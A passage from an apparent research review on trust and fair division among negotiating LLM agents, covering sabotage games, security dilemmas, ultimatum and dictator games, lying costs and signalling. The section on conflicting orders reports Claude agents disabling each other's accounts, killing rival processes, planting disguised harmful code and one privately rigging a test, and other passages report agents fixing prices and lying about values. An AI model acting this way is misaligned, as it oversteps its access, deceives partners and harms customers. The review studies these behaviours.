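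| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% (10.7) | 45.0% (10.7) | 68.5% (8.9) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% (12.7) | 47.0% (12.9) | 47.0% (12.6) |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% (11.5) | 48.5% (10.7) | 52.5% (10.3) |

Scores without guidance did not produce a statistically significant rise in agreement with any of the three methods the agents used to calculate them. With guidance, Grok reached more deals and reached them sooner. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when choosing its own criteria, but benefited less from knowing who it was.

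To test whether guidance improved the agents' judgement or their use of it, the researchers gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided ones had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the method. The scores already held useful information that the unguided agents had not been acting on. The guidance did little without that information. When guided agents received random scores, their agreement rate did not differ detectably from that of agents with no scores.

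The votes help explain the gap. Since a package could survive only one rejection, a saboteur that voted no made every honest vote decisive. Yet hard bargainers often joined the saboteur in rejecting acceptable packages. In groups with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of the failed negotiations between Gemini agents with trust scores, and in up to 48% of those between Grok agents. The agent whose vote blocked the deal had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases did it recognise in its private notes that its own vote was decisive. Some agents concluded the opposite, including one that reasoned that the saboteur would surely refuse, so the deal would fail "regardless of my vote".

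Agents were also less likely to accept good offers from partners they distrusted. Among offers that met the voter's minimum, agents accepted 46 to 58% from partners they trusted and 19 to 42% from partners they didn't. Distrust may not have caused this difference, because the distrusted partner was usually the saboteur, whose offers may have only just met the minimum.

But the same distrust can speed up a deal among the honest agents if they stop trying to satisfy the saboteur. Among the proposals examined, the share designed to pass without a particular party's vote was at most 13% without trust scores and 41 to 52% with scores and guidance.

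Part of the result comes from the prompts. Hard bargainers had instructions to accept a merely tolerable deal only on strong evidence that the other parties would concede no more. Trust scores gave them grounds to conclude this, and an agent without the instruction might use the scores differently. Knowing whom to distrust also seems to matter more than the overall level of trust. As reported earlier, starting every score at 0.1 instead of 0.9 had no detectable effect on the number of deals or how many rounds they took.

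### Attacking before the other side can

Distrust may end an interaction before any bargaining begins. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of agents play a *security dilemma*, in which each side might attack just because it fears an attack. In each period, each agent chose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. An agent's possible outcomes, from best to worst, were attacking alone, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other attacked. Without an attack, the game stopped after ten periods, but the prompt described the number of periods only as unknown.

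GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games against copies of themselves in every condition:

| Condition | Games with an attack | Attacks that came in the first period |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 52 of 80 (65%) | 51 of 52 |
| Public messages | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 33 of 34 |
| Three agents, no messages | 65 of 80 (81%) | 59 of 65 |
| Known end after ten periods, no messages | 80 of 80 (100%) | 60 of 80 |

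Allowing messages seems to have prevented many attacks. However, nearly all the attacks came in the first period, and agents could read each other's messages only in later periods, so the whole difference between the two conditions arose before either agent had read anything from the other. The result therefore can't show that agents believed each other's messages. Knowing that they could talk may have made them more hopeful, or writing a peaceful message may have made them more likely to choose peace.

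Without messages, Sonnet never attacked in the two-agent game with an unknown end, while GPT-5 nearly always did. Messages lowered the attack rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini but by only 5 for GPT-5.

An early attack isn't clear evidence of distrust either. If the game lasts only one period, attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, so a greedy agent would attack even a partner it fully trusted. Some agents did explain attacking as a precaution. GPT-5, for example, wrote that it guaranteed avoiding the worst payoff. When the agents knew which period was the last, others reasoned that cooperation would collapse at the end and so could not be sustained from the start. Even Sonnet attacked in every game in this condition. Chupilkin did not vary the agents' beliefs about their partner's character, and the agents had no price or compromise to discuss.

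### When a conflict looks like sabotage

Agents can also start to distrust each other when nobody has bad intentions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Their conflict lasted up to four hours, and the researchers ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

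Every model tested soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing its work. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's. Each had evidence of interference, because its work kept disappearing, but it was wrong about the motive.

The researchers classed each conflict as unresolved or as settled in one of three ways: by force, when one agent locked the others out; by passivity, when all but one gave up; or by truce, when all three agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or not at all, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often did so after recognising that the others had conflicting orders. They apologised in written notes, removed their harmful code, and asked for a human to step in.

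Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, though the Mythos models often locked the others out first and reversed this later. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the software. The agent working in Rust privately looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their orders, so an agreed test can end a conflict even if one side has chosen the test to suit itself.

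This evidence bears more directly on distrust than the security dilemma does, because the agents formed a belief about one another's motives and some later corrected it. But it doesn't show how much of the fighting that belief caused, since agents with incompatible orders might have fought even if they had understood each other from the start. A comparison group whose prompts disclosed all three sets of orders would help answer this. The experiment also used only Claude models, with three copies of the same model in each run.

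### What a short negotiation can mean

A negotiation may be short because the parties trust each other, because one of them gave in, or because one walked out, and the number of rounds doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Agents that give in too easily can look like excellent negotiators if judged only by speed and agreement rate. In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues, GPT-5.4-Mini agents running without step-by-step reasoning or trust scores reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations. They took an average of 5.8 rounds, less than half the time that Grok and Gemini took with the same mix of roles. But in 68% of the GPT-5.4-Mini deals, at least one agent accepted less than it would have got from no deal.

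Agents that agree quickly can also fail to share the information that matters most. In another experiment, Anthropic divided facts among four agents who had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts that only one agent held favoured the better one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups tended to rely on what everyone already knew, and an agent with decisive private information either withheld it or didn't press it.

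More trust would not be a simple remedy, because an agent that trusted every report would make some decisions quickly but wrongly when a source lied. In a related test, an agent chose between options using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

A fast deal can also harm people outside it. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell competing goods and gave them a private channel. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices, which can raise what customers pay.

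Walkouts also distort averages that cover only completed deals, as in the table of trust scores above. Suppose that, out of 100 trusting pairs, 90 reach a deal after six rounds on average. Of 100 distrustful pairs, 40 reach a deal after three rounds on average and the other 60 break off. The distrustful pairs look twice as fast because the average leaves out the 60 that broke off. Including the rounds before a walkout doesn't solve the problem, because early walkouts lower the average further. A speed comparison based on the MIT competition, where other agents often walked away from ruthless ones, would have the same problem.

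A better record would show the shares of negotiations settled, abandoned and still under way at each round. It would also give each side's gain over its disagreement point, so that readers could tell a compromise from a surrender. Studies of distrust in particular should separate negotiations where a worthwhile deal existed from those where none did, because leaving early is a mistake only if there is a surplus to share, and otherwise saves time.

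## Equal splits

Bargainers who can't agree on whose claims to believe can divide the goods equally, or divide the surplus so that both sides gain the same amount.

Suppose agents A and B are sharing ten units of good X and ten of good Y. A unit of X is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, and a unit of Y is worth 1 to A and 3 to B. They get nothing if they don't agree.

| Division | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
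|---|---|---|---|
| Halve both goods | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All X to A, all Y to B | 30 | 30 | 60 |

Both divisions split the surplus equally, but halving the goods loses a third of the possible total. Halving can also produce unequal gains. If a unit of Y were worth 5 to B, halving would give B 30 and A 20.

The advantage of halving is that A can do it without believing anything B says. If the agents try to equalise their gains instead, B can profit from a lie. If B says that a unit of Y is worth only 1.8 to it, A would give B all the Y and three units of X to make the gains look equal. Both would then seem to gain 21, but B would really gain 33. If B said that Y was worth only 1, the division that looked equal would leave A with 15, less than it would get by halving.

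A can protect itself without halving anything. It knows its own values, so whatever B says, it can refuse every division worth less than 20 to it. Distrust might still push agents towards halving, but they have a strong reason to halve only if they can't find a better division or would rather lose some value than risk being cheated.

Parties haggling over a single price have no goods to halve, and they can't find the midpoint of the surplus without knowing both reservation prices, but they can still meet halfway between their latest offers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. The seller's agent asked for about $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed to "split the difference" at $65. In a parallel run, where a smaller model represented the seller, the same buyer got the same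 bike for $38. The bike and what the buyer and seller wanted had not changed, so at most one of these prices can have split the surplus equally.

### Why bargainers might settle on half

An equal split may be a *focal point*, an outcome that each side expects the other to expect because it stands out. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, Schelling argued that focal points matter even when bargainers can talk. If there is a deadline, they eventually run out of time for another message, and each side has to guess what the other will do. Both can foresee this, so the obvious outcome influences the talks from the start. An equal split of a fixed sum may stand out, but if some deals create more value than others, the deal with the largest total may stand out too.

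Which division stands out can also depend on what the bargainers know. Suppose two people are dividing 100 lottery tickets, and the winning ticket pays $20 if the first person holds it but $5 if the second does. They could take 50 tickets each, or the first could take 20 and the second 80, so that each wins $4 on average. They can work out the second division only if they know both prizes. In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested how the effects of this information depend on which bargainer has it.

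*Information Bargaining* (2025) cites Lin and colleagues, who analyzed a large set of bargaining data and found that bargainers accepted equal offers more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

A language model may also propose half because it learned from human text that this is fair. Or the two sides may simply have equal bargaining power, in which case Nash's solution gives them equal gains when they bargain over money. These explanations and the idea of a refuge from distrust make different predictions:

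| Explanation | If distrust grows | If stakes grow | If the partner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point | No change while half still stands out | No change | No change if the partner sees the same obvious division |
| Learned fairness | No change, unless liars seem to deserve less | No change if the norm is a fixed share | More equal with people, if the norm is about people |
| Equal power | No change, unless one side now seems more stubborn | No change if both sides' gains grow in proportion | Follows the partner's patience and alternatives |
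| Refuge from distrust | More halving of goods | More halving, because a lie costs more | Less halving with a trusted partner |

### Sharing when nobody can refuse

The *dictator game* removes several of these explanations. One player divides a sum and the other has to accept its share, so the divider has all the power and doesn't have to worry that the other player will make a claim, refuse the split or break a promise.

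Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave such games to language models that anyone can download, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Most of the models offered close to half. The researchers described this with a standard formula for *inequality aversion*. When a player is ahead, its utility is

own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff),

where β measures how much it dislikes being ahead. Giving away one more dollar costs the player $1 but narrows the gap by $2, which is worth 2β. A player with β above 0.5 therefore gives until the shares are equal, and one with β below 0.5 gives nothing. The models' estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than is typical for people.

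The splits became less equal when the researchers disguised the task, for instance as a currency exchange, and the models kept more for themselves. The models' written reasoning also showed knowledge of some of the economics literature, so when they split equally they may have been repeating what people do in well-known experiments.

Such a norm plausibly comes from human text and feedback. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026), participants rated how appropriate different ways of dividing £10 were. They rated an equal split most appropriate, whether a person or a language model made the division.

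### Offers that the other side can refuse

In the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, language models don't converge on an equal split. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models propose how to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times, starting afresh each time, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent answers. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

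| Model | Average offer | Change in offer when stakes rise tenfold, in points | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 7.5% | +0.3 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33.1% | −5.1 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −9.3 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −13.2 | 36.3% |

People offer slightly more than 40% on average, and their most common offer is half. Llama 3.3's average looks similar, but it combines very high and very low offers. The researchers estimate that, with $10 at stake and an AI as the responder, the model offered about 92% when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. An average near half is therefore weak evidence that a model makes equal offers.

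DeepSeek did tend to offer half, but only to people. The most detailed regression in the paper implies these offers:

| DeepSeek's role and the responder | $10 at stake | $10,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Playing for itself, AI responder | 54% | 6% |
| Playing for itself, human responder | 50% | 50% |
| Advising a person, AI responder | 10% | 10% |
| Advising a person, human responder | 49% | 46% |

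A fixed focal point can't explain why DeepSeek's offer to another AI fell sharply as the stakes rose. A learned norm about how to treat people fits better, though DeepSeek may also have expected people to refuse offers below half. Such a norm would not explain every model's behaviour, because Gemma on average offered people less than it offered AIs.

Mistral and the Llama models made some offers above half. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig attribute these offers to *acceptance risk*, the risk that the responder will refuse. Many of the models' explanations described refusal as the main danger and fairness as a way to avoid it. In one, Mistral recommended keeping $1 and giving the other side $9. Inequality aversion can't explain these offers. A player that dislikes unequal outcomes has no reason to give more than half, since each extra dollar costs it money and puts it further behind.

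The models' explanations may not reveal what produced their offers, and some were based on a misunderstanding of the game, such as applying tit-for-tat to a single round. A better test would be to compare these offers with those in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. If a model gives away less there, the risk of refusal probably explains the difference.

Fear of refusal is a form of distrust, because it concerns how stubborn the responder is. It can produce an equal split without any concern for fairness. Suppose a selfish proposer thinks that the responder's lowest acceptable share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and m. For an offer s no larger than m, the chance of acceptance is s/m, so the proposer can expect to keep

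(1 − s) × s/m.

This expression is highest when s is one half. If m is 30%, the proposer should offer 30%, which the responder is sure to accept. If m is 50% or more, the proposer should offer half. In this example, growing suspicion raises the offer until it reaches half and has no effect after that.

The best offer can exceed half, but only if the proposer thinks many responders would refuse an equal split. A proposer who grows more worried about stubborn responders may therefore raise a low offer closer to half, or raise a generous one further above it. Qian and colleagues saw a similar tendency in their chip-trading game, where people favoured fair exchanges and language models offered concessions to win acceptance.

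### Haggling over a price

Models converge on equal splits even less reliably when they haggle. Shah and colleagues had copies of four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house. The seller could accept $225,000 or more and the buyer could pay up to $235,000, so a price of $230,000 split the surplus equally. People in the same scenario agreed on a median price of exactly $230,000, whether they could talk or only exchange numbers.

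When the models could talk, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini reached a median price of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus. The median was $226,300 with o4-mini, which gave sellers about 13% of the surplus, and $228,500 with GPT-4.1-nano, which gave them about 35%. Some sellers revealed their limit early, despite instructions not to.

Equal bargaining power didn't produce equal splits either. The researchers tested two more scenarios, one in which both sides were strong and one in which both were weak. When the prompts included details about the house, only one of the eight median prices was $230,000. The others were at or near one side's limit, and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in both scenarios.

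The prompts may have caused some of this. The prompts for strong and weak buyers gave a target price of $225,000, which was also the seller's minimum. A buyer that opened there may have been following its instructions rather than misjudging its power. The people who reached an equal split couldn't have calculated the midpoint, because neither side knew the other's limit. They may have settled on $230,000 partly because it was a round number between their offers.

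Larger models also differ in how they divide the surplus. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025), six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic bargained over an item that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 20 games per role against every opponent, including a copy of itself. An equal split would have given each side 10, but the models' average gains did not cluster around that figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but poorly as a buyer.

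The researchers then had copies of the same model bargain while they varied the surplus from 10 to 90. Sellers gained more than buyers until the surplus reached about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini, and buyers gained more above that. A researcher who tested Claude only at 50 could have mistaken the roughly equal gains there for a preference for equal splits.

Opening prices explain much of the variation in final prices. In another 100 games for each model, the researchers drew the seller's cost from between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value from between 60 and 80. The opening price's position between these two limits correlated with the final price's position at 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. This is *anchoring*, in which the first number has an outsized effect on the final one.

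Sellers often opened at 50 or another multiple of five, whatever the item had cost them. By coincidence, 50 is the average midpoint between cost and value, since the average cost is 30 and the average value is 70. Agents that always traded at 50 would therefore split the surplus equally on average without trying to. But in a game where the cost was 20 and the value 60, a price of 50 would give the seller 75% of the surplus. To show that agents aim for equality, a study has to check that the price in individual deals changes with both the cost and the value.

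Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that equally informed agents split roughly evenly on average. The same caution applies to this result, since symmetrical opening offers and concessions could have produced it.

### When one agent is stronger

Equal splits may depend on the two agents having similar abilities. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested over 30 models in more than 5,000 games that involved dividing items, negotiating treaties or choosing joint projects to fund. They ranked the models by LMArena Elo, a rating based on people's comparisons of chatbots' answers. More capable agents created more joint value, but also took more of it from weaker partners. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current models' abilities. Giving a model more computation to reason with did not reliably help it bargain.

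A fair outcome in these games isn't always an equal split. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 Princeton thesis, measured exploitation in the item and treaty games as a departure from the Nash solution, which can give the parties unequal gains. For joint projects, it used a rule under which those who benefit more contribute more. The thesis found the clearest exploitation in the item and treaty games, but the later abstract with the same title describes treaty bargaining as the most stable when capabilities differ. It therefore remains unclear how far a stronger agent can exploit a weaker one in treaty talks.

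In the multi-round ultimatum game, Ríos and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro kept about 83 out of 100 on average when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini. Proposers may have an advantage regardless of ability, but Gemini also did noticeably better in that role than the other models.

People may not notice when a stronger agent gets a better deal at their expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was the midpoint and each end meant unfair to one side.

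The article reports prices but not how buyers and sellers divided the surplus, so the splits could have been equal or very unequal. The estimates may also exaggerate Opus's skill at haggling, because agents chose whom to trade with and Opus may have found better opportunities.

Agents can capture most of the possible surplus without splitting it equally. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the supply-chain agents agreed in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before subtracting the cost of delay. How they divided it varied with the models' providers.

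### Whether distrust plays a part

The best evidence for equal splits comes from dictator games with open-weight models, where distrust can't explain the split. Some models also offer half in the ultimatum game under particular conditions. Studies of price haggling have found no general convergence on equal splits. None of these studies varied whether an agent expected its partner to lie.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) connects equal play with a measure of trust. The agents' combined actions set a price that affected their payoffs. When they valued the outcome about equally, they acted alike, even though one of them could have gained by acting selfishly, but they switched abruptly to selfish play when the gap between their valuations became large. The researchers' model included a trust parameter, which rose as the agents made concessions and collapsed near the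 end of the game.

But the researchers estimated this parameter from the agents' behaviour, so it can't show that trust caused the behaviour. The agents also became erratic when they could see only the sum of their actions, although that sum was all they needed to work out their payoffs. They may have needed to compare their own actions with their partner's to keep the two equal.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, distrust could explain the even splits when neither side knew the other's price, because the agents were also less credulous in that condition. Their opening offers could explain the splits just as well. Sarker and colleagues did vary starting trust, but their agents chose among packages of project terms, which have no obvious equal split.

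A direct test would have agents read a low or a high figure for how often past partners had lied, as in the rice experiment proposed earlier, and then propose a division of X and Y. If agents fall back on halving when they distrust a partner, they should propose it more often after reading the higher figure, and less often once they have verified information about their partner's values. A version with nine indivisible units of each good would make an exact half impossible, which should make halving less of a focal point.

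Researchers could also repeat the test with agents trained from scratch, like those of Cao and colleagues, which had no human text to learn fairness from. They would need to record the whole division in every case, because they could not tell from the agents' gains alone whether the agents had split everything in half or made a profitable exchange that happened to benefit both sides equally.

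## What can make a distrusted agent's message credible

Distrustful agents can split the goods in half without relying on each other's claims, but this doesn't help an honest seller with high costs, who needs the buyer to believe its stated cost. The buyer has reason to believe it only if the seller's training or circumstances make lying less attractive when its costs are low.

### Training an agent to be honest

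In the earlier example, the seller's cost is $20 or $60 with equal probability, and the buyer values the item at $80 and makes one final offer. A seller whose cost is $20 gains $40 if it claims a cost of $60 and the buyer believes it. If training has made the seller so reluctant to lie that it acts as though a lie cost it more than $40, it will tell the truth, and a buyer who knows this can safely offer $60 whenever the seller claims a cost of $60.

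Such a message is no longer strictly cheap talk, because a false one costs the sender something even if nobody checks it. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds a cost like this to Crawford and Sobel's model. A sender whose true type is t and who claims to be t′ bears the cost

k × C(t′, t),

where C rises more and more steeply with the size of the lie, and k sets how heavily lying weighs overall. If k is zero, the model is Crawford and Sobel's. The cost can come from an inner aversion to lying, but also from the effort of falsifying records or the risk of a penalty after an audit.

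Lying costs don't stop people from exaggerating. In the earlier example of the rice order, however much the grocer discounted the wholesaler's claim, the wholesaler could make up for it by exaggerating more. If bigger lies cost more, the wholesaler stops at some point. It might say 450 kg when it expects sales of 400, and a grocer who knows how much wholesalers exaggerate will order 400. The wholesaler doesn't fool the grocer and still bears the cost of lying. But if it truthfully said 400, the grocer would think it expected less.

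This correction fails near the top of the range. Sales can't exceed 1,000 kg, so the wholesalers who expect the highest sales have no room to exaggerate and end up making the same claims. Kartik shows that some of this bunching remains however costly lying is, though it almost disappears when the cost is very high.

A weak reluctance to lie can also help the seller whose cost is either $20 or $60. Suppose lying is as bad for the seller as losing $10. If the buyer always believed a claim of $60, every seller with a cost of $20 would lie, and if the buyer never believed it, none would. In equilibrium, half of these sellers lie, and the buyer offers $60 to a quarter of the sellers who claim a cost of $60. A lie then gains $40 a quarter of the time, or $10 on average, which just offsets the reluctance to lie. Two thirds of the $60 claims are true, which leaves the buyer indifferent between offering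 $60 and $20.

If a lie costs $30 instead, half of the low-cost sellers still lie, but the buyer offers $60 three quarters of the time. A stronger reluctance to lie therefore lets more honest sellers trade, but lies don't become rarer until the cost passes $40, when they stop.

### What the buyer would need to know

Training can make the seller's claim credible only if it produces a strong enough reluctance to lie, the buyer knows about it, and the seller's owner can't remove it later. Each of these conditions is doubtful for current agents.

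Models' honesty varies greatly with the situation. The same model could be honest in one of Shi, Zhang and colleagues' games and deceptive in another, and most models in *PieArena* lied more when they bargained over price alone. These models may still be somewhat reluctant to lie, since lies may have been worth more in some of these settings, but that reluctance was evidently too weak to prevent lying about prices.

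Even if a seller's model is reliably honest, the buyer usually sees only its messages, not which model wrote them, how that model was trained, or what the prompt says. Writing "I run on a model that never lies" doesn't help the seller, because a dishonest seller could write the same thing. Proof of the model's name would not be enough either, because the lie rates in *PieArena* depended on the setup as well as the model.

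The seller's owner also has a reason to make the model less honest, because the owner profits when a lie succeeds. A prompt may be enough to do this, as it was in the board game *Cooperate to Compete*. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, further training on profit lowered honesty scores. An owner could presumably also prompt an agent to be more honest, but would have trouble proving this to the buyer.

These doubts compound. Suppose the buyer is 75% sure of each of three things, assuming the ones before it are true: the seller's original training made it honest enough, no later training undid this, and the prompt doesn't override it. The chance that the seller is honest is then only 42%. In the earlier example, the buyer would pay $60 only if at least half of sellers were honest, so here it offers $20. If each figure were 80%, the chance would be 51%, and the buyer would pay the $60.

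### Signals and penalties

A seller can also support its claim by doing something that would not be worthwhile for a liar. In a 1973 model by the economist Michael Spence, able workers prove their ability through education, even if they learn nothing useful, because studying is easier for them than for other workers.

A signal like this works only if it costs an honest sender less than they gain from being believed, and costs a liar more than the liar gains. Suppose the buyer offers $70 to any seller it believes has a cost of $60. An honest seller then gains $10 and a liar gains $50. Paying $5 for an impressive website would prove nothing, because a liar would pay that too. No fee that is the same for both can work, since the liar has more to gain. Refusing an offer can work better. The rice seller's refusal of $1.72 was an effective signal because it would have cost a liar 72 cents and an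 honest seller nothing.

A fine for false claims also falls mainly on liars. If a lie gains the seller $40 and someone checks one claim in five, the fine F deters lying only if

F/5 > 40,

so it has to exceed $200. If a seller who gets caught also has to give back the $40, a lie gains only $32 on average, and any fine above $160 is enough.

The seller must be able to pay the fine. An agent with only $50 to lose faces an average loss of $10, even if the fine is larger. A buyer might therefore insist that a third party hold a large enough deposit. The checks must also be accurate. If they wrongly catch honest sellers 5% of the time, a $200 fine costs an honest seller $2 on average, so a seller with a cost of $60 would need at least $62.

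### A voluntary penalty in pre-trial bargaining

In *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) tested whether people can use a penalty to support a claim. Their 2,041 British participants played a game about a defective phone. The buyer had lost either 150 or 50 points because of the defect, and only the seller knew which. The buyer knew that the chance of the larger loss was two thirds.

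The seller made one settlement offer. If the buyer refused, the two went to trial, which cost each side 30 points, and the seller had to pay for the full loss. A trial was therefore worth 120 points to the buyer if the seller's case was weak (a loss of 150) and 20 if its case was strong (a loss of 50).

A seller who offers 20 is in effect claiming to have a strong case. A seller with a weak case can settle for 120 or copy this low offer, which costs 20 if the buyer accepts and 180 if the buyer refuses. Copying is cheaper on average only if buyers accept more than 37.5% of low offers.

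In some groups, the seller could also commit to a penalty if the buyer refused the offer. The penalty equaled the buyer's loss and went to a research fund, so the buyer gained nothing from it. A committed seller with a weak case would then lose 330 points after a refusal instead of 180. Buyers could accept up to 67.7% of low offers that came with a commitment before a seller with a weak case could profit by copying them.

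Each participant played 12 rounds against a computer program, as a buyer or as a seller with a weak or strong case. When the commitment was available, the program included it in every low offer and no high offers.

| Outcome | No commitment available | Commitment available |
|---|---|---|
| Human buyers accepted an offer of 20 | 13.9% | 19.4% |
| Human buyers accepted an offer of 120 | 92% | 86% |
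| Human sellers with a strong case went to trial | 54% | 45% |
| Human sellers with a weak case went to trial | 30% | 26% |

The commitment made buyers slightly more willing to accept low offers. More buyers may have believed the seller than this increase suggests, because a buyer who believed that the case was strong expected 20 points whether they accepted or went to trial, and so lost nothing by refusing.

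Buyers also became less willing to accept 120, the most they could get from a trial. Guerra and colleagues suggest that buyers took the missing commitment as a bad sign. If so, giving sellers a way to prove their claims can make buyers suspicious of those who don't use it.

The fall in trials is weaker evidence, because the researchers had programmed the computer buyers to accept committed offers more often. Human sellers didn't use the commitment very selectively. Those with strong cases used it 31.8% of the time and those with weak cases 24.0%. A buyer who saw only that a seller had committed should have raised their estimate of the chance of a strong case from 33% to just 40%. Sellers with strong cases were not significantly better off when they could commit.

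This experiment involved real bargaining, and buyers had a reason for suspicion from the start. But every buyer had the same reason, so the results don't show whether a commitment matters more when distrust is greater. The participants were people playing against a program with fixed rules, and learned agents might use the commitment differently.

### Evidence that the buyer can check

If the seller can prove its cost before the deal, the buyer doesn't need to trust it, and can learn the cost even from a seller who shows no proof. Suppose a seller's cost may be $20, $40 or $60, and every seller has an invoice that nobody can forge. Sellers with a cost of $60 will show theirs. The buyer will conclude that the others paid $20 or $40, so sellers with a cost of $40 do better by showing theirs too. Only sellers with a cost of $20 have no reason to, so the buyer can infer that a seller who shows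 no invoice paid $20. Kartik contrasts this full disclosure with the babbling that occurs when the parties' interests conflict strongly and lying is free.

This reasoning fails if some honest sellers have no invoice, since a buyer can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding a low cost. An invoice also proves only what the seller paid, which may differ from its reservation price. A seller who paid $60 for goods that nobody else wants might accept $30.

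Proving that an agent is honest is harder than proving a past cost. The seller's owner could show the buyer the agent's prompt, but that might reveal the seller's reservation price. An independent inspector could read the prompt in confidence and report only whether it allowed lying. The buyer would still have to trust the inspector and know that the owner hadn't changed the agent since the inspection.

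The customer-service experiment described earlier varied customers' distrust and let them check the models' claims, though the customers didn't haggle over prices. Distrustful customers caught more of the lies, but the models lied to them about as often as to trusting ones. Checking can therefore expose lies without deterring them, at least if the speaker doesn't take the chance of being checked into account.

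### Repeated dealings

A seller that expects more business may tell the truth to protect it. Suppose a lie gains the seller G today, but buyers discover it and stop trusting the seller, which costs it v in every later round. Let δ be the value of a gain one round later compared with the same gain now, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. Honesty pays if

G ≤ δv / (1 − δ).

If a lie earns the seller $40 and a good reputation is worth $10 a round, δ has to be at least 0.8. If buyers discover only half of all lies, the expected loss from lying halves and δ has to be at least 0.89.

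The seller also needs an identity it can't easily replace. If its owner can start a new copy under another name and win buyers' trust immediately, v is zero and honesty is less profitable than lying, however patient the seller is. Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this also hurts the honest ones.

A buyer who refuses even the first deal will never learn whether the seller is honest. A small first order reduces the buyer's risk, but dishonest sellers may also tell the truth about small orders so that they can lie about a large one, as in Sobel's model.

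### Mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repetition and reputation with two arrangements that constrain the players more directly, mediators and contracts. It used four *social dilemmas*, games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would. In its prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Promising to cooperate doesn't solve the problem, because defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does.

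In the repetition condition, the same players met repeatedly, with δ set at 0.8. Defecting on a cooperative partner gains 1 point now and can lose 1 point in each later round, so cooperation is worthwhile if δ is at least 0.5. In the reputation condition, players changed partners each round and could see their new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

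A *mediator* chose actions for any player that delegated to it, following a rule that everyone could read. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegated, but defect for a player that delegated alone. A player could then delegate without the risk of being exploited by the other player.

A *contract* changed the payoffs. If any player who defects must give the other 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and chose one by vote.

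The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each agent to maximise its own points and collected over 50,000 decisions. They scaled payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common.

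| Arrangement | Average score | Score after the population adapted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
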